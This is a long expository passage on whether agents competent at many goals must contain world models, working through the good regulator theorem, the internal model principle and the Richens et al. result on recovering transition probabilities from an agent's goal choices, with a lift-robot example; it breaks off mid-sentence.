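# Whether agents competent at many goals must contain world models

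## The question and the terms it needs

A world model is, roughly, something inside an agent that represents its surroundings and lets it predict the results of its actions. An agent here is anything that observes, acts and observes again, such as an animal, a robot or a game-playing program. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether capable agents need such a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent can do well at many different goals, some of them taking several steps, without having learned how its environment responds to actions. They prove that, under stated conditions, it cannot, because the environment's responses can be inferred from such an agent's choices to within a calculable error. How much this result settles depends on what "goal", "well" and above all "world model" mean.

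### Models in the head, and robots without them

The British psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, held that thought works by prediction. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will carry a train can represent the bridge in symbols, reason with them, and turn the result back into an expectation about the real thing, instead of building bridges and running trains over them. Craik suspected that nervous systems work in the same way, and pointed out that some machines already did. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but its output follows the water level because it adds up oscillations of different frequencies. Craik defined a model as any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. An organism with a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions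 could try out alternatives in its head, choose the best, and react to situations before they arose.

Early roboticists built machines roughly to this plan. Shakey, a mobile robot built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, viewed a room through a camera, merged what it saw into a logical description of the world, planned inside that description, and only then moved. It worked in bare, carefully lit rooms containing painted blocks, and it was very slow. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) concluded that the description was the problem. He proposed a robot that kept consulting its sensors instead, under the slogan "The world is its own best model." *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) had already given the reasoning: the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the task is to sense it properly and often enough.

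Herbert, a robot from the same laboratory, is the best example in support of this view. It wandered around looking for soda cans, picked them up and carried them back to where it had started. Its control system held no information for longer than three seconds, and the modules that produced its behaviour sent each other no messages. When one module had lined the robot up with a can, the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped and began to reach. Brooks noted that Herbert appeared to onlookers to be planning paths and building maps, though it was doing neither.

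The slogan was aimed at complete, central, symbolic descriptions, and Brooks accepted partial models. Another of the laboratory's robots, Toto, built a map of landmarks and used it to get from place to place. Brooks expected his approach to reach human intelligence, but he called it an empirical question whether he was right.

The robot Herbert had only one task, so it doesn't settle whether an agent competent at many goals must contain a world model. When designers know the task in advance, they can choose rules that suit how cans and doorways behave, and the robot never has to represent that behavior. They can't do this when the agent must pursue any goal someone gives it.

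### A robot at a lift door

This report uses one example throughout. A warehouse robot stands at a shut lift door and can press the call button or wait. If it presses, the lift arrives at the next step with probability 0.3; otherwise the door stays shut and the robot can try again. Waiting at a shut door never brings the lift. Once the lift has arrived, it leaves at the following step whatever the robot does, and the door is shut again.

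This is already a full environment of the kind the theorems assume. It has a finite set of states (door shut, lift there), a finite set of actions (press, wait), and a fixed chance of each possible next state for each state and action. That chance is the transition probability, and the whole arrangement is called a controlled Markov process. "Fixed" means that the 0.3 is the same on the first press and the fiftieth, which would not hold for a real lift with somebody holding the doors on the fourth floor. Every state must also be reachable from every other, so that no mistake is final. The theory would not cover a robot that could permanently break the call button. In the basic version, the robot also always sees which state it is in.

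A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's next action based on what it has seen so far. The policy "press whenever the door is shut" needs only the current state, while "press twice, then wait forever" needs a memory of the past. Both are deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which a policy returns a probability for each action, so "press with probability 0.8" is also a policy.

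A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as a second input. The lift robot, for example, presses the button when asked to bring the lift and waits when asked to keep the door shut. Such a policy formalises an agent that can be asked to do many things. The theorems need it because behaviour under a single goal can reveal very little. A robot whose only job is to bring the lift should press the button whether the chance of success is 0.3 or 0.9, so an observer couldn't tell which it was.

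A model-based agent has a component that predicts the results of possible actions, and it uses those predictions to choose what to do. Designers either supply that component or set aside a module to learn it, so it is clear where the model is, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* A model-free agent has no such component, and trial and error adjusts its policy directly. But "model-free" describes only the agent's design, not what it learns in training. Li and colleagues cite model-free navigation agents in which researchers found something like a map. So when Richens and colleagues ask whether there is a model-free shortcut to human-level AI, they are asking whether an agent without a designated model can also do without the information a model would hold.

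### Goals and their depth

Richens and colleagues build goals from sub-goals. Each sub-goal combines a set of acceptable outcomes with one of three time words, "now", "next" or "eventually". An outcome can include the agent's action as well as the state of the environment. For example, a simple goal for the lift robot is that the lift is there at the next step. The robot's best option is to press, which gives it a 0.3 chance of success.

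A multi-step goal strings sub-goals together in a fixed order. For example, the robot must eventually press at a shut door, next see the lift, eventually press at a shut door again, and next see the lift again. That makes four sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. The best possible chance of success is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If the first press does not bring the lift, the robot has failed the whole goal, however many times it presses afterwards. Without that rule, the robot could keep pressing until it had two successes in a row, which it would eventually manage with certainty, and its chance of success would no longer depend on the 0.3.

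A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals that must be met in sequence, however long they take. "The lift is there eventually" and "the lift is there at the next step" both have depth one, although the first will take the robot a little over three presses on average and could take fifty. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot must do the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. Each order is a sequence of three sub-goals, and completing either sequence is enough. The depth of the combined goal is that of its longest sequence, here three. Cifuentes notes that, with alternatives allowed, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Assuming that an agent is good at every goal up to depth n is therefore a strong assumption, even for quite small n.

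### What counts as doing well

Nobody expects a perfect agent, so the theory needs a measure of how far short an agent may fall. Richens and colleagues compare it with the best possible agent in the same environment, facing the same goal from the same starting point. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

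For the simple goal, the lift at the next step, a robot that presses succeeds three times in ten. No robot could do better, so its failure rate is 0. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between pressing and waiting succeeds with probability 0.15, half the best chance, so its failure rate is 0.5. A robot that waits never succeeds, so its failure rate is 1. The name is a little misleading, because the first robot fails most of the time, but the measure only counts failures due to an agent's bad choices, not its bad luck.

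An absolute standard would not work. If the theory required success at least half the time on every goal, no agent would qualify, because no robot can bring the lift at the next step that often. A theorem about such agents would apply to nothing. A lower bar would not work either. The best possible chance of bringing the lift on each of two presses is 0.09, on each of three it is 0.027, and on each of five about 0.002, so deep enough goals fall below any fixed bar. A bar of 5 per cent would also pass a robot that brings the lift *eventually* only one time in twenty, when all it had to do was keep pressing. Dividing the agent's chance of success by the best possible chance removes the difficulty of the goal from the score, which then reflects the quality of the agent's decisions.

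Because the measure is relative, certifying a failure rate requires knowing the best possible chance of success, which depends on the transition probabilities. A tester who does not know that the best possible chance is 0.3 cannot say whether a robot that succeeds three times in ten is flawless or mediocre. The definition is a condition on results alone and requires no particular inner workings. It does not assume that the agent is rational, has consistent preferences or plans ahead, which is why a conclusion about world models drawn from it is surprising.

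### Two things that go by the name of world model

The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The team separates two senses of the term, one centred on understanding the present situation and the other on predicting what comes next, and prefers to put understanding first. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, also calls the term ambiguous and reports a usage so loose that even a policy counts as implicitly containing a model. Under that usage, every capable agent trivially has a world model, since every agent has a policy.

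For Richens and colleagues, a world model predicts what actions do. It estimates every transition probability in the environment, with an error no larger than some stated amount. The lift environment has two states and two actions, so its model has four entries. Three are certainties, and the fourth is the 0.3 probability for pressing at a shut door. If an agent's model put that probability at 0.35, the model would have an error of 0.05. Craik's organism, which carries a model of its own possible actions and tries them out in its head, has a world model of this kind.

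Li and colleagues use "world model" differently, to mean a representation of the world's current state. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions. In their running example, a robot vacuum cleaner receives camera images of a living room, and the world model inside its network is the robot's current position on a simplified floor plan. Much of the evidence that neural networks model the world is of this kind. In a well-known case, researchers could read off the state of an Othello board from the internal activity of a network trained on the game. A better name for this is a state representation, which leaves "world model" for the predictor.

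An agent can represent the current state without knowing the transition probabilities, and it can know the probabilities without representing the state. The lift robot might have an internal signal that switches on exactly when the lift is there, while nothing in it reflects what the button does. A table containing the correct 0.3, on the other hand, does not determine whether the lift is there now. A proof that an agent's behaviour reveals transition probabilities therefore does not show that the agent has a clear internal representation of the current state, and finding such a representation does not show that the agent can predict anything.

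### Four claims about one number

Even when "world model" means only the predictor, a verb like "contains" can have different meanings. Richens and colleagues use it for information that the agent's policy determines, whereas Li and colleagues use it for information that a simple function can read from a network's internal state. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not show what the model is for, whether planning or anything else, or what the agent knows. Suppose somebody gives the lift robot a series of goals, studies its choices and infers the figure 0.3. The figure is *extractable* if some procedure can compute it from the robot's policy. It is *believed* if it is the robot's own estimate of what pressing the button does. It is *contained* if the robot's internal state stores it in a form that a simple procedure can read. It is *used* if altering the stored figure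 would change the robot's choices in the way we would expect from the new figure.

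## The good regulator theorem and what it leaves unproved

Long before Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby (1970) announced a proof that competence requires a model. Their paper in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, was titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. It asked whether the brain works by modelling its environment, as Craik had suspected, and concluded that it must. The title became a slogan, although Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024). Even *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computations, accepts that the theorem makes an internal model necessary.

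### The simplest optimal regulator

Conant and Ashby define a regulator as anything whose actions combine with the state of some system to produce an outcome. At an airport, the regulator is the control tower, the system includes the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, and the outcomes are everything that may happen there, good or bad. They write S for the system's state, R for the regulator's action and Z for the outcome, and assume that S and R together determine Z.

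They first describe good regulation as keeping outcomes within a set of good ones. For the proof they switch to another standard, under which a regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose that the lift robot's warehouse has a climate controller. The weather is cold, mild or hot, each with probability 1/3, and the controller can heat, do nothing or cool. The indoor temperature is then:

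| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20°C | 10°C | 0°C |
| Mild | 30°C | 20°C | 10°C |
| Hot | 40°C | 30°C | 20°C |

A controller that never does anything produces 10, 20 and 30 degrees equally often, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. A controller that heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days produces 20 degrees every time, so its entropy is zero. No other rule achieves zero, because 20 is the only temperature that appears in all three rows.

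If the controller chooses at random between heating and doing nothing on cold days, the warehouse is at 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 10 degrees with probability 1/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Making heating more likely on cold days lowers the entropy, because 20 degrees is already the more common outcome and becomes more common. The entropy keeps falling until the controller always heats on cold days.

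The proof generalises this step. If an optimal regulator sometimes takes different actions in the same state, those actions must lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, and the regulator would not have been optimal. Any remaining randomness doesn't affect the outcome, like tossing a coin to choose between two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity and remove it, which leaves exactly one action for each state. The theorem therefore proves only that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state.

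### Where the slogan goes wrong

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". They had considered other definitions, using examples that ranged from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to distorted relief maps and subway maps, but found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They conceded that one could make almost any claim true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions.

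Their definition admits regulators that nobody would call models. Suppose the warehouse is deep underground and stays at 12 degrees in any weather without heating or cooling. A controller that always does nothing then produces an outcome with zero entropy and uses no randomness, so it satisfies the theorem, but its action carries no information about the weather. The outcome need not be desirable either. *A Straightforward Explanation* borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which is excellent regulation by the entropy standard.

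The proof also gives the regulator direct access to the state. In the climate example, the controller receives "cold", "mild" or "hot". The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of what people mean by modelling, such as working out the weather from incomplete evidence. The "every" in the title is wrong on the paper's own terms, since Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, although they dismiss those as needlessly complicated.

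More important for the question of world models, the theorem does not address predicting the results of actions. A world model of the warehouse would be the nine-cell table, which gives the effect of every action in every kind of weather. The controller needs only a three-entry rule that assigns one action to each kind of weather. Somebody who knew that this rule achieved zero entropy could infer that the three cells it selects contain the same temperature, but not what that temperature was or what the other six cells contained. The designer may well have used the full table to find the rule, but the controller can follow the rule without the table.

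### Storing evidence before the task is known

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth suggested that the 1970 paper might have the most misleading title and summary of any work of mathematics. He then looked for conditions under which something like the title would be true.

Wentworth first replaces the regulator's direct view of the state with evidence about it, such as a weather forecast. The regulator chooses the action that does best on average given that evidence. Two forecasts that imply the same probabilities for the weather pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way, as if it had calculated the probabilities and discarded the forecast. But it need not calculate anything, since a list pairing forecasts with actions would produce the same behaviour. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*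 (2025) proves a similar result for regulators that minimise entropy, and also notes that these theorems concern the regulator's inputs and outputs and do not determine its internal structure.

Wentworth reaches a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure by changing the timing. The regulator receives evidence, stores something, and only later receives its task. Suppose that the climate controller receives a forecast in the evening, cannot consult it again, and must either heat or not in the morning. The forecast puts the chance of a cold day at 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9. If heating on a warm day is as bad as failing to heat on a cold one, the controller should heat whenever the chance of cold is above 0.5. It then needs to store only "heat" or "don't heat", so it can store the same thing for forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9.

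Now suppose a lorry arrives in the morning with either ordinary goods or chocolate. For ordinary goods the two mistakes are equally bad, as before. For chocolate, needless heating is four times as bad as a missed cold day, so the controller should heat only if the chance of cold is above 0.8. The controller should therefore heat for both loads if the forecast is 0.9, for neither if it is 0.2, and only for ordinary goods if it is 0.6. Since it does not yet know what the lorry will bring, it has to store something different for each of the three forecasts.

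If there were more forecasts to separate, a third kind of cargo with a different threshold would separate more of them. Wentworth calls a set of tasks sufficiently rich if, whenever two pieces of evidence imply different probabilities for the state, at least one task has a different best choice under each. With such a set, the regulator's memory must differ whenever the probabilities differ. If the regulator also stores as little as it can, its memory will be the same for pieces of evidence that imply the same probabilities. Each possible content of its memory then corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the system's states, which is why Wentworth calls the memory a model.

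The variety of tasks matters most, because a regulator with a single task can keep its decision and discard the reasons for it. The other conditions are also needed. If the cargo were known in advance, the regulator could store just the action. If it could read the forecast again in the morning, it would not have to store anything, which is how Brooks's robots worked. If its memory were unlimited, it could store the whole forecast, including irrelevant details, and still choose the best action. The proof also requires the regulator's decisions to be optimal, which is rare in practice.

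Even when all the conditions are met, the result falls short of a world model in two respects. First, the theorem does not specify how the memory encodes the probabilities. The three entries in the controller's memory could be "red", "green" and "blue", so there is no guarantee that a simple procedure could recover the probabilities from them. Second, the memory in this example describes the weather but not the effects of heating or cooling. The unknown state could instead be a fact about how the environment responds, such as how often a lift comes when called. The memory would then have to hold an estimate of a transition probability, but only if the evidence bore on that probability and the tasks depended on it. Richens and colleagues also rely on a variety of goals, but they infer the model from the agent's choices and assume nothing about its memory.

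### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more exact result, the internal model principle. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, studied linear systems, whose responses are proportional to what drives them. They proved that a controller that keeps some quantity on target even when the system's parameters shift slightly must receive feedback about that quantity and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the target and the disturbances. For example, when a car on cruise control climbs a long, even slope, the slope pulls on it with a constant force, so the copy has to be a component whose output stays constant when nothing drives it. An integrator, which adds up past errors in speed, is such a component, and Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives it as the familiar example. Once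 the speed is right, the error is zero, and the integrator keeps supplying the extra throttle needed for the hill. The principle does not require a model of the car or any prediction of what a different throttle setting would do, and it does not cover controllers that stay only roughly on target. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that a complete nonlinear counterpart is not generally available without further structural assumptions.

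### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Wonham later stated the principle for systems in general, linear or not. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions behind that version, one of which is that the controller runs without input while it is on target. This excludes controllers that must keep correcting for noise. They also observed that the "model" in their formulation of the principle is a map between two systems, so it is part of the designer's description of those systems and need not be a mechanism inside the controller.

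In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, the same four researchers (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) then made the outside observer part of the theory, asking when an observer can consistently treat a system as having beliefs about its environment. A simple thermostat shows how this works. The temperature rises by one degree at each step when the heater is on and falls by one degree when it is off. The thermostat receives a signal only at 21 degrees, when it switches the heater off, and at 18, when it switches the heater on. Its goal is to keep the temperature between 18 and 21.

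Start the thermostat at 18 degrees with the heater on, and it cycles for ever through six combinations: on at 18, 19 and 20, then off at 21, 20 and 19. All six meet the goal, and each leads to another of the six. Virgo and colleagues require nothing more of a good regulator than this: there must be some set of combinations of agent and environment, all of them acceptable, that the pair never leaves once inside. To find the belief that goes with each internal state, the observer collects the environment states paired with it in that set:

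belief(x) = all environment states y such that (x, y) is in the set.

When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" the temperature is 18, 19 or 20, and when the heater is off, it "believes" the temperature is 19, 20 or 21.

These beliefs change as a reasoner's would. Somebody who believed that the temperature was 18, 19 or 20, and then heated for one step, would expect 19, 20 or 21. If the signal for 21 arrived, they would conclude that it was 21, and the thermostat switches to the state whose belief includes 21. If no signal arrived, they would conclude that it was 19 or 20. The thermostat's belief remains 18, 19 or 20, which is vaguer but still true, and the definition allows an agent to forget. Virgo and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being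 met. The proof is short because never leaving the set and updating consistently are the same condition in different notation.

The theorem covers every successful regulator, however complicated or wasteful, and does not require optimality or rich tasks, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer must attribute the same belief to it at all times, roughly that the world is in one of the states in which the door stays open. Virgo and colleagues accept that the theorem applies to the doorstop, but advise against taking that interpretation very seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs about a case change with each clue. Many systems fall between the two, and they leave open how to measure a model's triviality.

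They also acknowledge that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which set of combinations to use. Another observer could choose differently and attribute different beliefs to the agent, but the system's real dynamics determine which interpretations are consistent.

These beliefs are also sets of possibilities without probabilities, in a world without chance, so the theorem cannot yield a figure like the lift's 0.3. Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random environments is not straightforward. An observer cannot learn from the theorem how the environment works, because to write down the thermostat's beliefs, the observer must already know that the heater raises the temperature by one degree per step.

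## Recovering transition probabilities from an agent's choices between goals

Anyone who can press the lift's button a few hundred times and count the arrivals can measure the 0.3 directly. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models*, the conference version of *General agents contain world models*, that an observer can also estimate it without touching the lift, knowing only which states and actions exist. The observer gives the robot a series of goals, notes its first action for each one, and calculates a figure close to 0.3 from those actions. The method relies on the robot being good at pursuing the goals, and the maximum error depends on how good it is and how deep the goals are.

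### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 1 deals with one transition at a time: action a in state s leads next to state s′ with probability p. The environment must be of the same kind as the lift's: finite, with fixed transition probabilities, every state reachable from every other, and the current state always visible to the agent. It must also offer at least two actions. The theorem makes two assumptions about the agent. Its goal-conditioned policy is deterministic, though it may draw on a memory of everything that has happened so far. And its failure rate is at most δ, for some δ below 1, on every goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. Under these assumptions the policy determines an estimate p̂ of the transition probability, with

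|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

"Determines" means that a single procedure computes p̂ from the agent's choices alone, for every such agent and environment. Running it for every transition produces a complete world model.

The bound shrinks as the goals get deeper and grows as the agent gets less competent. It also depends on p through the term p(1 − p), which is largest when p is a half and zero when the action always or never leads to s′. For a very competent agent (δ far below 1) and deep goals, the proof gives a better rate, with the error scaling as δ/√n + 1/n. The 1/√n term disappears when the agent is perfect (δ = 0).

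### A goal whose first action is an answer

The proof constructs the procedure. Suppose that the lift is standing there when the observer gives the robot its goal. The lift will leave at the next step whatever the robot does, so the robot's first action has no effect on the world. The goal gives that action a meaning. To achieve it, the robot must do one of two things:

- press now, and then have the lift arrive **at most** k times in ten presses at a shut door; or
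- wait now, and then have the lift arrive **more than** k times in ten presses at a shut door.

In this probe goal, the robot must press ten times at a shut door whichever option it picks, and it can't influence how many presses succeed. It can only decide at the start whether few or many arrivals are more likely, and its first action reveals that decision.

Probe goals can be written in terms of sub-goals, but each option takes many sequences to write out. One sequence that satisfies the "few" option is: press now, eventually press at a shut door, next see the lift, eventually press at a shut door, next see no lift, and so on until there have been ten presses. Ten presses have 1,024 possible patterns of outcomes. When k is 3, the 176 patterns with at most three arrivals make up the "few" option, and the other 848 make up the "many" option. Each sequence has one sub-goal for the opening action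 and two for each press, so its depth is 21. In general, a probe goal with N attempts at a transition has depth 2N + 1, so a competence guarantee that reaches depth n covers probe goals with up to (n − 1)/2 attempts.

### Why only p matters

After each arrival, the lift robot is back at a shut door without having to act. In a larger environment, an agent might end up far from state s after trying action a, and have to return through unreliable doors and corridors before it could try again. If that journey affected its chance of success, the agent's choice between "few" and "many" could depend on the reliability of the route back as well as on p.

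The proof rules this out in two steps. First, because every state is reachable from every other, a simple policy can always take the most promising step towards s and start again from wherever it lands after a setback. This policy eventually returns to s with probability 1, and delays don't matter because the sub-goal requires only that the agent return "eventually". Second, the proof shows that no other policy can do better. It adds a hypothetical action that takes the agent straight to s from any state. An extra option can't make the best possible agent worse, so the best chance of success with this action is at least as high as without it. The best chance with the action is easy to calculate, and it equals what the simple policy achieves without it. The simple policy is therefore optimal.

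The best possible chance of getting exactly r successes in N attempts is then the ordinary binomial formula,

N! / (r! (N − r)!) × pʳ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ,

which is the chance of r heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Adding up the terms from r = 0 to k gives the best chance for "few", and adding up the rest gives the best chance for "many". The two chances always add up to 1.

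### Where the robot switches

A deterministic robot has to commit itself. If it presses, it has given up on "many", because every sequence in that option starts with waiting. Its chance of success is now at most the best chance for "few". Its failure rate also guarantees that this chance is at least (1 − δ) times the better of the two options. Putting these together, a robot that presses has shown that

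chance of few ≥ (1 − δ) × chance of many,

and a robot that waits has shown the same with "few" and "many" exchanged. A robot with a third action available, such as ringing a bell, could not use it here, because that would forfeit both options and give a failure rate of 1.

The observer now gives the robot the same probe goal with k = 0, then k = 1, and so on. As k rises, "at most k arrivals" gets easier and "more than k" gets harder, so at some point the robot must switch from waiting to pressing. With p = 0.3 and N = 10, the chances and the choices are:

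| k | At most k arrivals | More than k arrivals | Perfect robot | Robot with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | waits | waits |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | waits | waits |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | waits | may do either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | presses | may do either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | presses | presses |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | presses | presses |

A perfect robot switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10, or 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may press at k = 2, since 0.383 is more than half of 0.617, and may still wait at k = 3, since 0.350 is more than half of 0.650. It must wait at k = 1 and press at k = 4, so it switches at 2, 3 or 4, and the observer's estimate will be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

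The observer does all this without seeing a single arrival. The robot's first action is enough, and the observer could end the trial there.

### From the switch to the bound

Call the switching point k\*. The robot pressed at k\* and waited at k\* − 1. Since the chances of "few" and "many" add up to 1, the two inequalities simplify to a statement about X, the number of successes in N attempts: the chance that X is k\* or less, and the chance that X is k\* or more, are both at least

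(1 − δ) / (2 − δ).

For a perfect agent this is one half, so k\* is the median of the binomial distribution. It is one third when δ is 0.5 and one eleventh when δ is 0.9, so k\* cannot be far out in either tail.

To turn "not far out" into a number, the proof uses Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, which holds for any distribution: the chance of landing t or more standard deviations above the average is at most 1/(1 + t²). Below the average the same limit applies. If k\* is t standard deviations from the average, then 1/(1 + t²) has to be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which works out to t ≤ 1/√(1 − δ). The average number of successes is Np and the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)), so

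|k\* − Np| ≤ √( Np(1 − p) / (1 − δ) ).

Dividing by N gives the error of the estimate k\*/N, and replacing N by (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem.

For the lift with ten attempts, the bound is 0.145 for a perfect robot and 0.205 for one with δ = 0.5. The actual errors are smaller, at zero for the perfect robot and at most 0.1 for the other. The bound is loose because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution, and a binomial distribution has much thinner tails than the inequality allows for.

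To get the faster rate at small δ, the proof replaces Chebyshev's inequality with the normal approximation to the binomial. The improvement is easiest to see with a perfect agent, where the error is at most 1/N because the median of a binomial distribution is never more than one away from its mean. With 1,000 attempts at the lift, that is 0.001, compared with 0.0145 under the general bound.

The paper uses two slightly different estimates. The general bound is for k\*/N, while the small-δ calculation and the published pseudocode (Algorithm 1) use (k\* − ½)/N. In the lift example, a perfect robot switches at 3 out of 10 whenever p is between 0.259 and 0.355. The estimate k\*/N is 0.3, near the middle of that range, while (k\* − ½)/N is 0.25, just outside it. Subtracting the half also prevents the estimate from recovering certainties exactly. If an action never leads to s′, then "more than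 0 successes" is impossible, so a robot with any failure rate below 1 must choose "at most 0", and k\*/N is exactly zero, as the theorem's bound requires. Algorithm 1 starts its search at k = 1 and subtracts a half, so it would return 0.05. These differences matter little with hundreds of attempts, but the theorem's bound may not hold at the extremes if the algorithm is implemented as printed.

### How good the agent has to be

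*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, summarises the theorem as an error of order 1/√n "even for agents that usually fail". That is correct for any fixed failure rate below 1. A robot with δ = 0.9 may have as little as a tenth of the best possible chance of achieving each goal, and we can still estimate the 0.3 accurately from its choices if the goals are deep enough.

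The goals have to be very deep, though. For a guaranteed error of 0.05 at p = 0.3, a perfect robot needs 84 attempts. With δ = 0.9, the bound requires 840 attempts, which means goals with 1,681 ordered sub-goals. The bound overestimates the number needed here too, and calculating directly from the binomial distribution gives roughly 170 attempts.

A failure rate of 0.9 on goals that deep is also harder to meet than it sounds, because a slight error about the lift can cause almost total failure on some of them. A robot might plan flawlessly but act as if the lift came with probability 0.35. On the ten-attempt probe goals, it makes the same choices as a perfect robot. With 168 attempts, a perfect robot would switch at 50 and this one switches at 59, so it chooses wrongly on nine of the probe goals. On the worst of them, k = 58, it waits, which succeeds only if the lift arrives more than 58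 times. The chance of that is about 0.09, against 0.91 for the option it turned down, so its failure rate on that goal is about 0.9. With 840 attempts, the worst failure rate would be above 0.99. By the theorem's contrapositive, an agent whose choices imply a wrong probability cannot stay competent at every depth.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, reach a similar conclusion by another route and treat it as an objection. They consider policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. If such a policy has 95 per cent of the best possible chance of completing some task, then it has less than a tenth of the best possible chance of completing the task 45 times, returning to the starting point each time. With enough repetitions, that fraction falls below any fixed standard. They conclude that no imperfect agent of this kind has a single failure rate that holds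 for goals of unlimited depth.

Theorem 1 assumes competence only up to a particular depth n. But the objection shows that, for a given imperfect agent, δ rises with n. If 1 − δ shrinks faster than 1/n, the bound gets worse as the goals get deeper. The theorem's best bound for a real agent may therefore come at a modest depth, and it may not be very tight there.

The procedure also has a practical difficulty, because it returns a number for any agent, however incompetent. A broken robot that presses in response to every goal would produce the estimate 0. To know how far to trust the estimate, the observer must know δ, and nobody can certify δ without already knowing p. Accordingly, the test that Lu and colleagues propose for deciding which transitions an agent handles well takes the true probability, or a reliable measurement of it, as an input. The theorem therefore gives no easy way to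 learn how an unknown environment works by questioning an agent of unknown quality. It establishes how much information about the environment an agent's choices must carry, given how competent the agent is.

### A small family of goals

The proof uses very few of the goals on which Theorem 1 assumes competence. For each transition it needs only the N probe goals from k = 0 to k = N − 1, since the answer at k = N is known in advance. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, a follow-up co-written by Richens, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) put the total at the depth times the number of transitions in the environment. That is still a lot of goals for a large environment, but the number grows only in proportion to the depth.

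The observer can avoid trying every k by starting in the middle, moving up if the agent waits and down if it presses, and halving the remaining range each time. For 840 attempts, this takes ten goals. The proof works with any pair of neighbouring values at which the agent goes from waiting to pressing, even if an imperfect agent switches back and forth near that point.

So the assumption the proof uses is much weaker than the one in the theorem's statement, but it is also rather peculiar. An agent could be excellent at fetching, cleaning and delivering and still be hopeless at choosing between two sets of several hundred patterns of lift arrivals. It might know that the lift comes three times in ten but be unable to work out whether "at most 48 in 168" is a good bet. Richens and colleagues accept that their procedure can underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent with a good model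 may plan badly and so choose badly between probe goals.

Algorithm 2, which the authors used for their experiments, has simpler goals, with only two sequences in each. The first goal settles which outcome is likelier: press and then get one arrival, or wait and then get one failure to arrive. At the lift, 0.7 beats 0.3, so the robot waits. The observer then fixes a run of ten failures in a row, with a chance of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.0282, and offers it against runs of arrivals of increasing length. One arrival has a chance of 0.3 and two in a row 0.09, so the robot chooses those. Three in a row have a chance of 0.027, and the robot switches to the ten failures. The observer therefore knows that p³ is less than (1 − p)¹⁰ while p² is more, and takes the halfway point by solving

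p^2.5 = (1 − p)^10.

The solution is 0.276. The paper describes this method's error bounds as weaker than those of Algorithm 1, but the goals are much easier to state, and Cifuentes later proved a guarantee for two-sequence goals of this kind.

### Counting exactly

The general bound is loose partly because of how the probe goals divide the possible outcomes. Lu and colleagues change the options from "at most k" and "more than k" to "exactly k" and "exactly k + 1". Two neighbouring counts are equally likely when p is (k + 1)/(N + 1), so the k at which a perfect agent switches options places p between two neighbouring points on an even grid. In the lift example, exactly three arrivals (0.267) are likelier than exactly two (0.233) or exactly four (0.200). The robot's switch therefore puts p between 3/11 and 4/11, with a midpoint of 0.318. The error is at most half a grid step, or 1/22 (about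 0.045), compared with 0.145 from Theorem 1.

For imperfect agents with δ below 0.5, their bound is
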